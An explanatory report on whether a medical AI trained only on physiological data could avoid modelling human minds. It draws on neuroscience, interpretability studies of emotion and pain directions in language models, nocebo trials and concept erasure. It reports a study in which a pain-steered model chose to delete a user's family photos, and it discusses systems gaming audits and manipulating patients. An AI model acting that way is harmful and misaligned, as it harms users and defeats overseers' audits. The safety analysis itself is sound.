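Brain scans also show a division between bodies and minds. In *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years*, Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues (2018), from Rebecca Saxe's group at MIT, scanned 122 children and 33 adults while they watched a silent Pixar film. In the film, a crocodile bites a stork, and a cloud fears that the stork will abandon him. The researchers compared brain regions that earlier work had linked to perceiving other people's pain with regions it had linked to thinking about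 other people's minds.

In adults, activity in different "mind" regions correlated at 0.48 on average, and activity in different "pain" regions at 0.35. The average correlation between a mind region and a pain region was −0.17, so one set tended to be less active when the other was more active. Among 17 three-year-olds, the corresponding figures were 0.21, 0.23 and 0.05, which suggests that the division exists by that age but is weaker. The team also identified the moments in the film when each set responded most strongly in adults. These moments totaled about two and a half minutes, and the strongest responses of the two sets overlapped for only two seconds.

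Richardson and colleagues counted emotions, beliefs and desires together as "mind", so their results do not separate emotions from beliefs. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much the correlations reflect the brain's own organisation and how much the film, which mostly showed pain and thoughts at different times. Another imaging study, described in *Ideological values are parametrically associated with empathy neural response to vicarious suffering*, found separate networks for empathy with emotional suffering, such as from a divorce, and empathy with physical injuries. Empathy with emotional suffering relied more on thinking about the other person's mind. In brain scans, emotions therefore tend to group with beliefs, whereas Weisman's participants grouped fear with pain.

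A medical AI has to represent other people's pain, and this may require more psychology than feeling pain does. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* identified one pattern of brain activity for people's own pain and another for pain they saw in others. Each pattern distinguished high from low pain perfectly in new people, but did no better than chance on the other kind of pain. Information about which limb hurt was in regions for bodily sensation when the pain was the person's own, and in regions associated with thinking about minds when it was someone else's. This is a reason to doubt that a system that worked anything like a brain could represent patients' pain without any psychology.

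### What language models represent

A trained model may not separate sensations, emotions and beliefs the way people do. The body has nerve fibres dedicated to pain, while a language model learns about pain, fear and belief from the same text. Researchers have recently begun to look for representations of each inside language models.

The best-known study of emotion is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern, or vector, for that emotion.

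In one test, the researchers gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. The emotion vectors responded differently to safe and dangerous doses. A physiology-only system would still need the symptom, drug and dose in that message, yet the model connected them with emotion. But the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a system trained without any text about frightened people might not make that connection.

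Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that these vectors probably represent emotion concepts rather than emotions. They point out that the same human emotion produces varying patterns in the brain, and that fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, for which they see no equivalent in the model. This is a reasonable objection to saying that the model has emotions, but it matters less to a developer who wants to exclude human models, because that developer has to worry about a system that represents patients' fear even if the system never feels fear itself.

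Sofroniew and colleagues presume that language models also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, but they did not look for them. The closest study of pain is Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, which examined 25 models. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 others about such things as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations, then calculated:

pain direction = average activity for pain sentences − average activity for other sentences

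The result distinguished the two sets of sentences almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00, but much simpler programs that only average the meanings of individual words reached 0.84 to 0.88.

How separate pain appears from emotion in these models depends on what the researchers subtract. They measured overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With the formula above, pain had a similarity of only 0.12 to fear and 0.21 to negative emotion. But the "other sentences" included frightening and upsetting ones, so the subtraction removed much of what pain shares with fear and distress. When the researchers subtracted neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain and negative emotion therefore overlap heavily in these models, though each also has a component the other lacks.

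Tagliabue and colleagues also use "pain" much more broadly than a doctor would, to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. When they artificially increased activity along the pain direction, the models wrote about being worthless or unloved and almost never mentioned a body. This is poor evidence about how a model would represent physical pain, such as a sore knee.

In a narrower test in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told the model Gemma-2-9B to choose a number from 1 to 3 to earn points, and added that one choice would bring a feeling of pain or pleasure. Their classifiers perfectly distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts using activity in the model's earliest layers. But the prompts used the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a simple word count also recovered much of the difference. Bianco and Shiller also did not test the classifiers on new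 prompts.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how language models track what characters believe. The researchers gave models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance and stores the matching labels together. To answer the question, it uses the character and container labels to look up the right drink. The researchers tested this by copying the model's internal activity from processing one story into its processing of another, and the answers changed as predicted, for example from "coffee" to "beer".

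This lookup is not specific to beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues think models use it for many kinds of reasoning. A medical system would need something similar to track which of two patients felt sick after which drug. If so, developers could not remove belief tracking simply by deleting this mechanism. However, the models used an extra step when a story stated that one character could see what the other was doing, and a system trained on coded findings would be less likely to learn that step.

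Research on safety training offers the clearest sign that one kind of psychological content in a model can change without much change in another. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that disabling the effects of safety training made models attribute minds to chatbots, robots and animals much more readily. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that the same kind of change made no significant difference to two tests of reasoning about other people's mental states (−1.43 and +0.17 percentage points). So researchers can change how readily a model attributes minds without much affecting how well it reasons about them. Neither study tried to remove a model's ability to reason about beliefs while keeping its knowledge of nausea, which is the separation a physiology-only system would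 need.

All of these models learned from ordinary human writing. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained only on measurements and coded findings distinguishes sensations from emotions, or learns about beliefs at all.

### Which content creates which danger

The safety arguments against human models give developers a reason to treat the four kinds differently. The argument goes roughly like this:

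1. A system games audits and manipulates people mainly by using what it knows about their beliefs, their desires and how they influence one another.
2. Data about sensations contain little of this knowledge.
3. So keeping sensations adds little to the risk of gaming and manipulation.
4. Mind crime (mistreating a simulated mind) involves states that are bad for whoever has them, and pain is the clearest example.
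5. A system that models pain is more likely to produce such a state than one that models only beliefs.
6. So keeping sensations adds more to the risk of mind crime than keeping beliefs does.

Premise 1 is plausible for deliberate deception, since knowing that an auditor has a headache does very little to help a system mislead her. Knowing her emotions is more useful. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that language models learn about emotions because a person's emotional state helps predict what she will say or do next. This is a good reason to group emotions with beliefs when the concern is manipulation.

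But a system can influence people without information about their beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that language models can persuade people without planning around their mental states. A system could likewise lower symptom ratings by shifting patients' thresholds. Sensations can also give a system power over people. A patient who depends on a machine for pain relief has a strong reason to do what it recommends, even if it has little information about her mind. Premise 1 therefore applies much better to deception than to influence in general, and removing beliefs from the data would protect people less than its supporters might hope.

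Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the form of the data. The entry "nausea: 5 out of 10" contains almost nothing about what a patient believes or wants, but a paragraph in her own words might contain a great deal, even if it is only about nausea. Coded entries can also be used to check whether a treatment worked. Premise 2 seems right for coded entries that a system uses only to make a diagnosis, and weaker when developers also reward the system for improving those scores.

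*Thoughts on Human Models* also warns that developers may encode a goal wrongly, a danger the argument leaves out. Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example is an objective with a plus sign where there should be a minus. With that error, a system meant to minimise pain scores would maximise them, even if it understood nothing about anyone's beliefs. Developers would presumably notice such a crude mistake in testing, but subtler ones are possible. This is more a reason to be careful about making pain scores a goal than to keep them out of the data.

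Premise 4 is widely accepted, but it doesn't single out bodily pain. Grief and despair are bad for people too, and some philosophers think frustrated desires can be bad for whoever has them even if they cause no unpleasant feeling. Concern about mind crime therefore applies about as strongly to emotions as to sensations, and perhaps also to some attitudes.

Premise 5 is the weakest, because representing pain is different from being in pain. QMR-DT, a diagnostic program that links diseases to findings, has entries for pain, but nobody thinks it suffers. A pain score in a database is very different from the detailed models of people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

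Tagliabue and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a language model's representation of pain acts like pain. They increased activity along the pain direction in a version of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained to stop denying that it has feelings. The model then chose to delete a user's family photos rather than do nothing 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they added a random pattern of the same strength and 0 percent without any intervention.

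With the intervention, however, the model was less likely to press a button that promised relief from the supposed pain. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one for both about half the time. This looks more like disrupted decision-making than suffering, though Tagliabue and colleagues suggest it could resemble the passivity of animals in inescapable pain.

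They also found that the pain direction responded to insults and threats aimed at the model but not to users' suffering. Users' descriptions of migraines, broken arms and kidney stones produced the lowest response of all 21 types of conversation, below even casual chat. If that result holds for medical systems, reading about patients' pain is unlikely to put a system into a pain-like state. The comparison is imperfect because the conversations differed in content as well as in who was suffering.

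The greater risk of mind crime may come from modeling physiology. A system designed to model the body in great detail might eventually simulate nociception, the brain's response to it and the resulting behavior. If any computation could be in pain, that simulation seems a much better candidate than a list of symptom codes. Developers could build it without any symptom reports, so removing reports from the training data would do little to prevent this. Developers worried about it would have to limit how closely their system simulated a nervous system.

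The argument supports keeping sensations as coded findings, because they add only a small risk of manipulation and the worry about mind crime barely applies to them.

### Symptoms that cross the line

Several important symptoms are not plainly sensations, so the obvious rule of keeping sensations and removing emotions, attitudes and social knowledge would be a bad one for medicine.

People having anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, may feel a sudden sense of impending doom. Doctors take this seriously because it can come before the reaction is obvious. It is a kind of dread, and many patients express it as a belief, such as "I think I'm going to die." The rule would delete it as an emotion, an attitude or both. But a doctor only needs to know that intense dread came on within minutes of a bee sting, not what the patient thinks will happen to her.

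This suggests a better rule, which is to keep the fact that a state occurred, with its strength and timing, and remove what the state is about. The rule would allow an entry such as "sudden dread: severe, began 14:10" but not "afraid of leaving her children without a mother".

The revised rule also works fairly well for air hunger, the feeling of not getting enough air. In 2008, Robert Banzett and colleagues reported that healthy volunteers found air hunger more unpleasant than hard breathing of similar intensity, so the unpleasantness seems to be part of the symptom rather than a later reaction to it. A system could store ratings of intensity and unpleasantness and leave out the patient's fear that she will suffocate in her sleep, although that fear may be what brought her to the hospital.

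Loss of appetite is the absence of a desire, and wanting to eat is an attitude if any desire is. A developer who strictly removed desires would lose a common early clue to cancer, liver disease and kidney failure. Weisman's participants would probably find this absurd, since they grouped both hunger and desire with the body. The revised rule keeps "appetite: reduced" but removes the patient's reason for eating less, which is sometimes essential to the diagnosis. A patient who avoids food because she is terrified of gaining weight may have anorexia nervosa, but a system given only the information that she was eating less might look for a tumour.

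"Brain fog" fits none of the four kinds. People use the phrase for trouble with concentrating, remembering or finding words, often after chemotherapy or a viral infection such as COVID-19. They are describing how well they can think rather than the content of their thoughts, much as someone with weak legs describes how well she can walk. A system could record this as a loss of function without recording any of the patient's beliefs. It would still have to represent the patient as someone who thinks, which is a small step towards a human model.

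Loss of pleasure is a main symptom of depression and is also common in Parkinson's disease. In the survey, pleasure was associated mainly with the body and depression mainly with the heart, so it is unclear whether the symptom should count as a sensation or an emotion. The revised rule would keep "pleasure: reduced" and remove "no longer enjoys seeing her grandchildren". This loses some clinical detail, but it also withholds the kind of detail most useful for persuading the patient of something.

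The revised rule fails for suicidal thoughts. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its most prominent warning on montelukast, a common asthma drug, because of psychiatric side effects that include suicidal thoughts. A system that recommends asthma treatment needs to account for this risk, even if its developers want to limit what it learns about minds. But if they remove what the thoughts are about, the entry records only that the patient has been thinking. Developers could make an exception and use a label with no meaning to the system, such as "serious event 12", so that it learned to avoid the drug in patients at risk. Someone would still have to ask patients about their thoughts to know when to apply the label.

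## How symptoms depend on and reveal psychological states

If developers keep every sensation as a coded finding but remove the beliefs and fears around it, they also remove some of what causes sensations. A system trained on this data would be missing fear as one of the causes of dizziness. It might still learn about fear from the symptoms, because frightened or depressed patients tend to report more symptoms than other patients.

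### Symptoms caused by expectation

A nocebo effect is a symptom that someone has because they expect to have it. A patient who reads that a tablet causes headaches may get one even if the tablet has no active ingredient. Trials of COVID-19 vaccines provide a lot of data on this, because many participants received an injection of salt water without knowing it. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 of these trials, with 45,380 participants. The table shows the percentage who had each reaction, usually within a week of the injection.

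| Reaction | Placebo, first dose | Vaccine, first dose | Placebo, second dose | Vaccine, second dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any whole-body reaction | 35.2% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 61.4% |
| Headache | 19.3% | 28.5% | 16.2% | 43.0% |
| Fatigue | 16.7% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 43.1% |
| Fever | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Redness where the needle went in | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

Haas and colleagues divided the placebo rates by the vaccine rates and concluded that nocebo responses accounted for 76 percent of whole-body reactions after the first dose and 52 percent after the second. These figures probably overstate the effect of expectation, because many people have a headache or feel tired in any given week, and the analysis had no comparison group that went without an injection. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that people may blame an injection for symptoms they would have had anyway. The low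 rate of fever on placebo could mean that expectation produces symptoms more easily than signs, or only that fevers are rarer than headaches.

In 2020, Frances Wood and colleagues reported a trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, in 60 people who had previously stopped taking them because of side effects. Each person took a statin in some months, a placebo in others and nothing in the rest, and rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average rating was 8.0 with no tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins, so the placebo raised ratings about 90 percent as much as the statin did. People who have already given up a drug may be unusually prone to nocebo effects, but background symptoms can't explain the increase, because they would also have appeared in the months without tablets.

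Expectation also changes the body. In 2006, Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues gave healthy volunteers an inert tablet and told them it would make the pain from a tourniquet worse. Their pain and stress hormones both increased. The anti-anxiety drug diazepam prevented both increases. Proglumide, which blocks a chemical messenger called cholecystokinin, prevented the extra pain but not the rise in stress hormones. A physiology-only system could represent cholecystokinin's role, but it could not trace the pathway's activation to the researchers' warning.

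The system could still handle some nocebo effects without any concept of expectation. It could learn from trials that 19 percent of people have a headache after an injection of salt water, and account for this when estimating how often a vaccine causes headaches, which is why trials include placebo groups. It would have more trouble predicting how the rate varies between settings. In trials for irritable bowel syndrome, the share of patients with side effects on placebo ranged from 3 to 75 percent, according to *Nocebo response intensity and influencing factors in the randomized clinical trials*. Some of this range must come from how researchers asked about side effects, but some may come from what they told patients to expect. Haas and colleagues warn that leaflets listing headache and fatigue may make both more common. A system that knew only physiology would have no reason to predict this,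 and it might attribute the placebo headaches to the injection itself.

### Dizziness and pain without visible damage

The woman who has been dizzy for four months may have persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD). The Bárány Society set out the criteria in *Diagnostic criteria for persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD)* (2018). In summary, they are:

1. The patient has dizziness, unsteadiness or non-spinning vertigo on most days for at least three months, for hours at a time.
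2. It gets worse when she is upright, when she moves or something moves her, and when she looks at moving objects or complex patterns.
3. It began with something that causes dizziness or upsets balance, such as an inner-ear disease, another illness or psychological distress.
4. It causes significant distress or interferes with her life.
5. No other disorder explains it better.

According to one account, persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD) starts with a normal reaction to sudden dizziness. People stiffen, take shorter steps and rely more on their eyes, as they would on ice. Most people stop doing this when the danger has passed, but people with PPPD do not. Anxiety seems to be part of the reason, because patients who are very anxious and closely monitor their balance during a sudden inner-ear illness are less likely to recover fully.

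Specialists disagree about whether this makes PPPD psychological. The Bárány Society calls it a functional disorder, meaning the balance system works badly without visible damage, and says it is "not a structural or psychiatric condition." A commentary from a psychosomatic medicine clinic, *Persistent-postural perceptual dizziness (PPPD)*, is subtitled "Yes, it is a psychosomatic condition!"

Kothari, Bhansali and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent postural–perceptual dizziness*, provide some evidence for each side. They assessed 75 patients in India, of whom 88 percent had at least mild anxiety or depression by a low cut-off. At the more usual cut-off, 44 percent had depression and 33 percent had anxiety. Balance test results were largely normal and mostly unrelated to how disabled the patients felt. Patients without anxiety or depression reported about as much disability as the others, so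 Kothari and colleagues suggest that mood influences the illness but is not its main cause. This comparison is weak because only nine patients had neither condition.

If a patient had months of dizziness but normal test results, a system that had never learned about anxiety might infer damage too small for the tests to detect and recommend more scans. It might also treat her report as a mistake. Either could harm her, through unnecessary tests or a lack of treatment.

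However, the system could learn that dizziness with a certain duration and certain triggers is labeled PPPD and treated with balance exercises, without modeling the mechanism behind it. Doctors likewise treated malaria with quinine for centuries before anyone had seen the parasite. An explanation of the mechanism doesn't have to include fear, either. *Visual and vestibular motion perception in persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD)* suggests that patients wrongly predict what they will sense when they move, perhaps because their thresholds for sensing motion have changed. A developer could store that explanation as physiology.

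The label seems adequate for diagnosis but less so for treatment. In the study by Kothari and colleagues, a neurologist first explained the illness to each patient. All then had balance exercises and cognitive behavioral therapy, which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and some took antidepressants. Median disability fell from 40.4 to 8.0 on a 100-point scale within three months. Without a control group, the study can't show which part of the treatment helped, or how many patients would have improved without it. If the explanation helped, it did so by changing what patients believed. A physiology-only system could recommend an explanation but would have trouble writing one.

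Chronic primary pain raises a similar problem. This diagnosis in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current International Classification of Diseases, covers fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and many cases of long-term back pain. According to IASP's *Definitions of Chronic Pain Syndromes*, the pain must have lasted or kept recurring for more than three months, must cause emotional distress or interfere with daily activities and social life, and must not be better explained by another chronic pain condition.

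ICD-10 classed a related diagnosis as a mental disorder and excluded patients whose pain came with an underlying disease such as rheumatoid arthritis. *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11* (Barke, Korwisi and Rief, 2022) describes the new diagnosis as "agnostic regarding the etiology", meaning it doesn't depend on the cause. So doctors already use it as a label that doesn't specify a mechanism. Developers could apply it without recording emotions, because interference with daily life is enough for the diagnosis. But they would miss a patient who still goes to work and sees friends while the pain makes her miserable.

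### The biopsychosocial argument

ICD-11 states that biological, psychological and social factors contribute to all chronic pain. This wording follows the biopsychosocial model, which the American physician George Engel proposed in 1977. Engel was arguing against a medicine that tried to explain disease entirely through measurable biology, which is roughly what a physiology-only system would practise. His argument runs as follows:

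1. A biochemical abnormality is not enough to make someone ill. Laboratory tests can show diabetes in a person who feels well.
2. Patients describe illness in terms of feelings and behavior, so doctors must understand these to connect an illness with its biochemistry.
3. People's lives and states of mind affect when a disease appears, how it develops and when they decide that they are sick.
4. Correcting the abnormality does not always make the patient well.
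5. So a medicine that considers only the body leaves out part of what it is trying to explain and treat.

The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi objected in 2009 that the biopsychosocial model is too vague to guide anyone. It lists biological, psychological and social factors without specifying which matter in a given illness, so doctors can emphasise whichever they like. For example, many doctors blamed stress for stomach ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A medical AI system that ignored stress might have been less likely to make that mistake.

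Engel's premises are hard to deny for persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (PPPD) or chronic pain, and a physiology-only system would certainly leave something out. A developer needs to know how much worse the system's decisions would be, and Ghaemi is right that Engel's biopsychosocial model provides no way to work this out. The decisions would probably be slightly worse for a broken wrist and much worse for PPPD. For most illnesses, someone would have to measure the difference.

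### Symptom counts and mood disorders

If psychological states help cause symptoms, then symptoms contain information about psychological states. In *Physical Symptoms in Primary Care*, Kroenke, Spitzer and colleagues (1994) measured how much information the symptoms contained by studying 1,000 patients at four American clinics. The patients answered questions about 15 common physical symptoms, such as back pain, dizziness and nausea, and their doctors used a structured interview to diagnose mood and anxiety disorders.

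| Number of symptoms | Had a mood disorder | Had an anxiety disorder | Likelihood ratio for a mood disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2 to 3 | 12% | 7% | 0.39 |
| 4 to 5 | 23% | 13% | 0.85 |
| 6 to 8 | 44% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 9 or more | 60% | 48% | 4.3 |

The last column is a calculation from their figures. A likelihood ratio shows how much more common a finding is in people with a disorder than in people without it, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a probability:

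odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

Spitzer, Williams and colleagues (1994) report in *Utility of a New Procedure for Diagnosing Mental Disorders in Primary Care* that 26 percent of the same patients had a mood disorder. The odds of a mood disorder before counting symptoms were 0.26 / 0.74, or 0.35. Among patients with nine or more symptoms, the odds were 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, which is 4.3 times as high.

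Suppose that only 10 percent of patients at another clinic have a mood disorder, and that the same ratios apply. Before counting symptoms, the odds of a mood disorder are 0.11. For a patient with nine symptoms, the odds rise to 0.11 × 4.3 = 0.47, a probability of about 32 percent. For a patient with one symptom, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent. A system could distinguish these patients without any information about their moods.

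The count is much less informative about the woman with dizziness. Her dizziness and nausea are both on the list. If she had no other symptoms, she would be in the group with a 12 percent rate of mood disorder, below the average for these clinics. If she were also tired and sleeping badly, the rate would be 23 percent.

The pattern is partly a matter of definition, because tiredness and trouble sleeping are on the list of physical symptoms and also count towards a diagnosis of depression. The doctors had also seen the patients' answers about symptoms before they made their diagnoses. Illness can also make people depressed. In *Medically Unexplained and Explained Physical Symptoms in the General Population*, mood disorders were more common in people with symptoms than in a control group, whether or not doctors could explain the symptoms. These explanations matter less to a developer trying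 to keep information about mood out of a system than to a doctor deciding what to treat, because symptoms carry information about mood whatever the reason for the correlation.

### Two ways to ask about depression

Psychiatrists face the same overlap when they ask physically ill people about depression. The PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire from 2001, has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Three are about poor sleep, tiredness and appetite. A total of 10 is a common cut-off for likely depression. A chemotherapy patient could score 9 on those three questions alone, and slight trouble concentrating would bring her to 10 even if she didn't feel sad.

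Anthony Zigmond and Philip Snaith designed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale in 1983, with seven questions about depression and seven about anxiety. They left out symptoms such as fatigue, headache and poor sleep because physical illness often causes them, and based most of the depression questions on loss of pleasure.

The Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale works reasonably well as a screening test. A 2002 review by Ingvar Bjelland and colleagues found that it correctly classified roughly 80 percent of people with each disorder and 80 percent of people without it. But it does not fully exclude physical symptoms. It asks whether people feel slowed down, which could be a symptom of Parkinson's disease, and whether they get a feeling like butterflies in the stomach.

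Scores on the scale still rise with physical symptoms. *Follow-up study on health care use of patients* found that primary care patients without a psychiatric disorder averaged 4 physical symptoms and a score of 8 out of 42, while those with anxiety or depression averaged 11 symptoms and a score of 21. Zigmond and Snaith had removed most of the overlap in wording, but physical symptoms and psychological distress still tended to occur in the same people. If a developer kept only the questions about physical symptoms, the answers would therefore still correlate with anxiety and depression.

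### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the presence, in data that developers kept, of information about what they removed. Mutual information provides a way to measure it. If K is the kept data and R is the removed data:

I(K; R) = H(R) − H(R | K)

H(R) is an observer's uncertainty about R, in bits, before seeing K, and H(R | K) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The leakage is zero only if K and R are statistically independent.

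The figures from Kroenke and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the leakage. With a 26 percent chance of a mood disorder, the uncertainty about one patient is 0.83 bits. If the five groups, from fewest symptoms to most, contain 18, 24, 23, 22 and 13 percent of patients, which would match the 26 percent overall rate, the average uncertainty after counting symptoms is 0.68 bits. The count therefore leaks about 0.15 bits, or 18 percent of the original uncertainty. The full list of symptoms would leak at least as much, because it also gives the count.

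### Erasing depression from a list of symptoms

A developer might hope to keep the symptoms and mathematically remove what they reveal about depression. The best-known tool for this is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). It treats each patient as a list of numbers and changes the numbers so that no linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum, can do better at detecting depression than a guess that ignores the data. *LEACE* proves that this happens exactly when depressed patients and other patients have the same average on every number. The formula is:

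erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − average)

W rescales the data so that the numbers vary equally and are uncorrelated, P picks out the part related to depression, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This adjustment changes the data less on average than any other linear adjustment that achieves the same result.

An invented example shows how this affects symptoms. Suppose half of all patients are depressed and that, within each group, scores for fatigue, pain and nausea vary independently and by the same amount. The formula then moves each patient along the line joining the two groups' averages.

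| | Fatigue | Pain | Nausea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for depressed patients | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average for other patients | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient A, before erasure | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Patient A, after erasure | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Patient B, before erasure | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Patient B, after erasure | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

Patient A has cancer and is not depressed. Her symptoms form the same pattern that distinguishes depressed patients, so erasing that pattern makes her scores match the average patient's, and her doctor loses the evidence that she is ill. Patient B's main problem is nausea. Erasure preserves most of her nausea score but lowers her scores for fatigue and pain, although neither was unusual. Erasure would usually do less damage to a list of hundreds of numbers, because removing one pattern leaves many others. The damage depends on how closely the symptoms of depression resemble those of the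 diseases a doctor is looking for, and many diseases share fatigue, pain and poor appetite with depression.

Erasing several psychological states would be worse. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case where the concept to erase has as many independent parts as the data, so the method has to set everything to zero, even though some of the correlations are small. If the data were three symptom scores, erasing depression, anxiety and worry about illness could leave nothing. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) found in experiments that erasing objects and artistic styles from other AI models also damaged concepts the researchers wanted to keep, partly because they were correlated with the erased ones.

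He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a better formula would not solve this. Suppose 30 percent of depressed patients and 10 percent of other patients have a certain illness, and a system's score for it averages 10 points higher in people who have it. If the score depends only on the illness, depressed patients will score 2 points higher on average (10 × 0.2). Full linear erasure requires that difference to be zero. So either the score must stop detecting the illness, or depressed patients must get different scores from other patients who are just as ill.

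He and colleagues distinguish what a diagnosis reveals from what the rest of the data adds. They tested this on chest X-rays, in which a collapsed lung often goes with a chest tube. After standard erasure, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The data had looked safe because attempts to detect the tubes across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. The researchers' method erases only the differences within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to standard erasure, and revealed little or no more about the tubes within each diagnosis than standard erasure did.

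This seems a more sensible goal for symptoms too. Developers would accept that cancer makes depression more likely and try to remove only what else the record reveals about a patient's mood. They would still lose some real differences in fatigue between patients with the same cancer, and they would need to know which patients were depressed to set up the erasure. Both methods also guarantee protection only against linear classifiers. If some depressed patients sleep far too much and others far too little, their average sleep may be normal, but a neural network could still learn that both extremes suggest depression.

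### Inferring depression and understanding depressed people

Leakage measures how well someone could guess from the data that a patient is depressed. Kumar and Garrabrant were more worried about systems that model human judgment. A table of symptom counts leaks information about thousands of patients' moods but contains nothing about what depressed people believe, what they hide from their families or what would persuade them to accept a treatment. A system could learn much more about how to influence those patients from a novel about depression, even though the novel leaks nothing about any of them.

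There is no sharp boundary between symptoms and psychological states. A capable system trained on symptom codes might notice that fatigue, poor sleep and pain occur together in people with no common disease, and represent this pattern as a number. That number could closely track depression even if the word never appeared in the data, but it would only describe which symptoms occur together. If the records also showed which of these patients missed appointments, changed their answers after reassurance or agreed to surgery when a doctor pressed them, the system could start using the same number to predict how people respond to pressure. Removing those behavioral records would probably do more to prevent manipulation than disguising how tired the patients were, and would harm diagnosis much less.

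## How medical classifications and privacy rules divide symptoms from psychology

Developers could avoid judging which records are psychological if an existing medical classification or privacy rule separated them well enough. Hospitals code illnesses with a classification that has a chapter for mental disorders. Librarians index medical papers under headings that include psychology, and American privacy law gives a therapist's private notes more protection than the rest of a patient's record. A data filter based on one of these divisions would take little work to build, since the data is already labeled. Its developers could also defend it by citing a public standard, which is easier than defending their own theory of pain.

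### Five symptoms in three systems

Many hospitals still code illnesses with ICD-10, the predecessor of the World Health Organization's ICD-11. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains a list of terms for medical papers called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). The headings form a tree, and one heading can sit on several branches. The table shows where four common symptoms fall in each system. It includes anxiety for comparison, because a filter for psychology would presumably remove it.

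| Symptom | ICD-10 (5th edition) | ICD-11 | MeSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | R52, general symptoms | MG30–MG3Z, general symptoms (2025) | Signs and symptoms, psychological phenomena, and nervous-system physiology (2026) |
| Nausea | R11, digestive symptoms | MD90, upper digestive tract (2025) | Signs and symptoms |
| Fatigue | R53, general symptoms | MG22, general symptoms (2025) | Signs and symptoms |
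| Dizziness | R42, cognition, perception, emotional state and behaviour | MB48, nervous-system symptoms (2025) | Signs and symptoms (2025) |
| Anxiety | F41.9, mental disorders | MB24.3, mental or behavioural symptoms (2026) | Emotions (2026) |

All three systems put anxiety on the psychological side. They disagree about dizziness and pain.

### ICD-10 and the doctor's theory of the cause

In the NHS's ICD-10 code browser, *Symptoms and signs involving cognition, perception, emotional state and behaviour* lists dizziness in the same block as hallucinations, hostility and physical violence. A developer who deleted this block as psychological would lose dizziness, the main complaint of the woman whose tests were all normal, along with coma and loss of smell. Pain and fatigue would remain, because the NHS's *General symptoms and signs* groups them with fever and swollen lymph nodes.

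Deleting only ICD-10's chapter on mental disorders would keep dizziness, but it would also keep nervousness, worry, suspiciousness and suicidal thoughts, which ICD-10 classifies as symptoms unless they are part of a mental disorder. ICD-10 has no such symptom entry for anxiety, and the NHS's *Neurotic, stress-related and somatoform disorders* lists "Anxiety NOS" (not otherwise specified) under F41.9, a mental disorder. The filter would therefore keep a complaint the doctor recorded as "nervous" but delete one recorded as "anxious".

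A more serious problem is that a symptom's chapter often depends on what the doctor thinks caused it. Vomiting is normally classified as a digestive symptom, but the NHS's *Symptoms and signs involving the digestive system and abdomen* refers coders to the mental-disorders chapter if the vomiting is "psychogenic", meaning it has a psychological cause. Loss of appetite and pain have similar pairs of entries. Two patients could vomit equally often and describe their nausea in the same words, and the filter would keep one patient's symptoms and delete the other's because their doctors attributed the vomiting to different causes. A system trained on the remaining data would also learn that vomiting hardly ever has a psychological cause.

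ICD-10 classifies "fatigue syndrome" as a mental disorder, but as a disease of the nervous system when it follows a viral infection. Yet the WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that doctors have not agreed on a definitive way to diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome. A filter based on ICD-10's chapters would therefore rely on a distinction that doctors can't draw with confidence.

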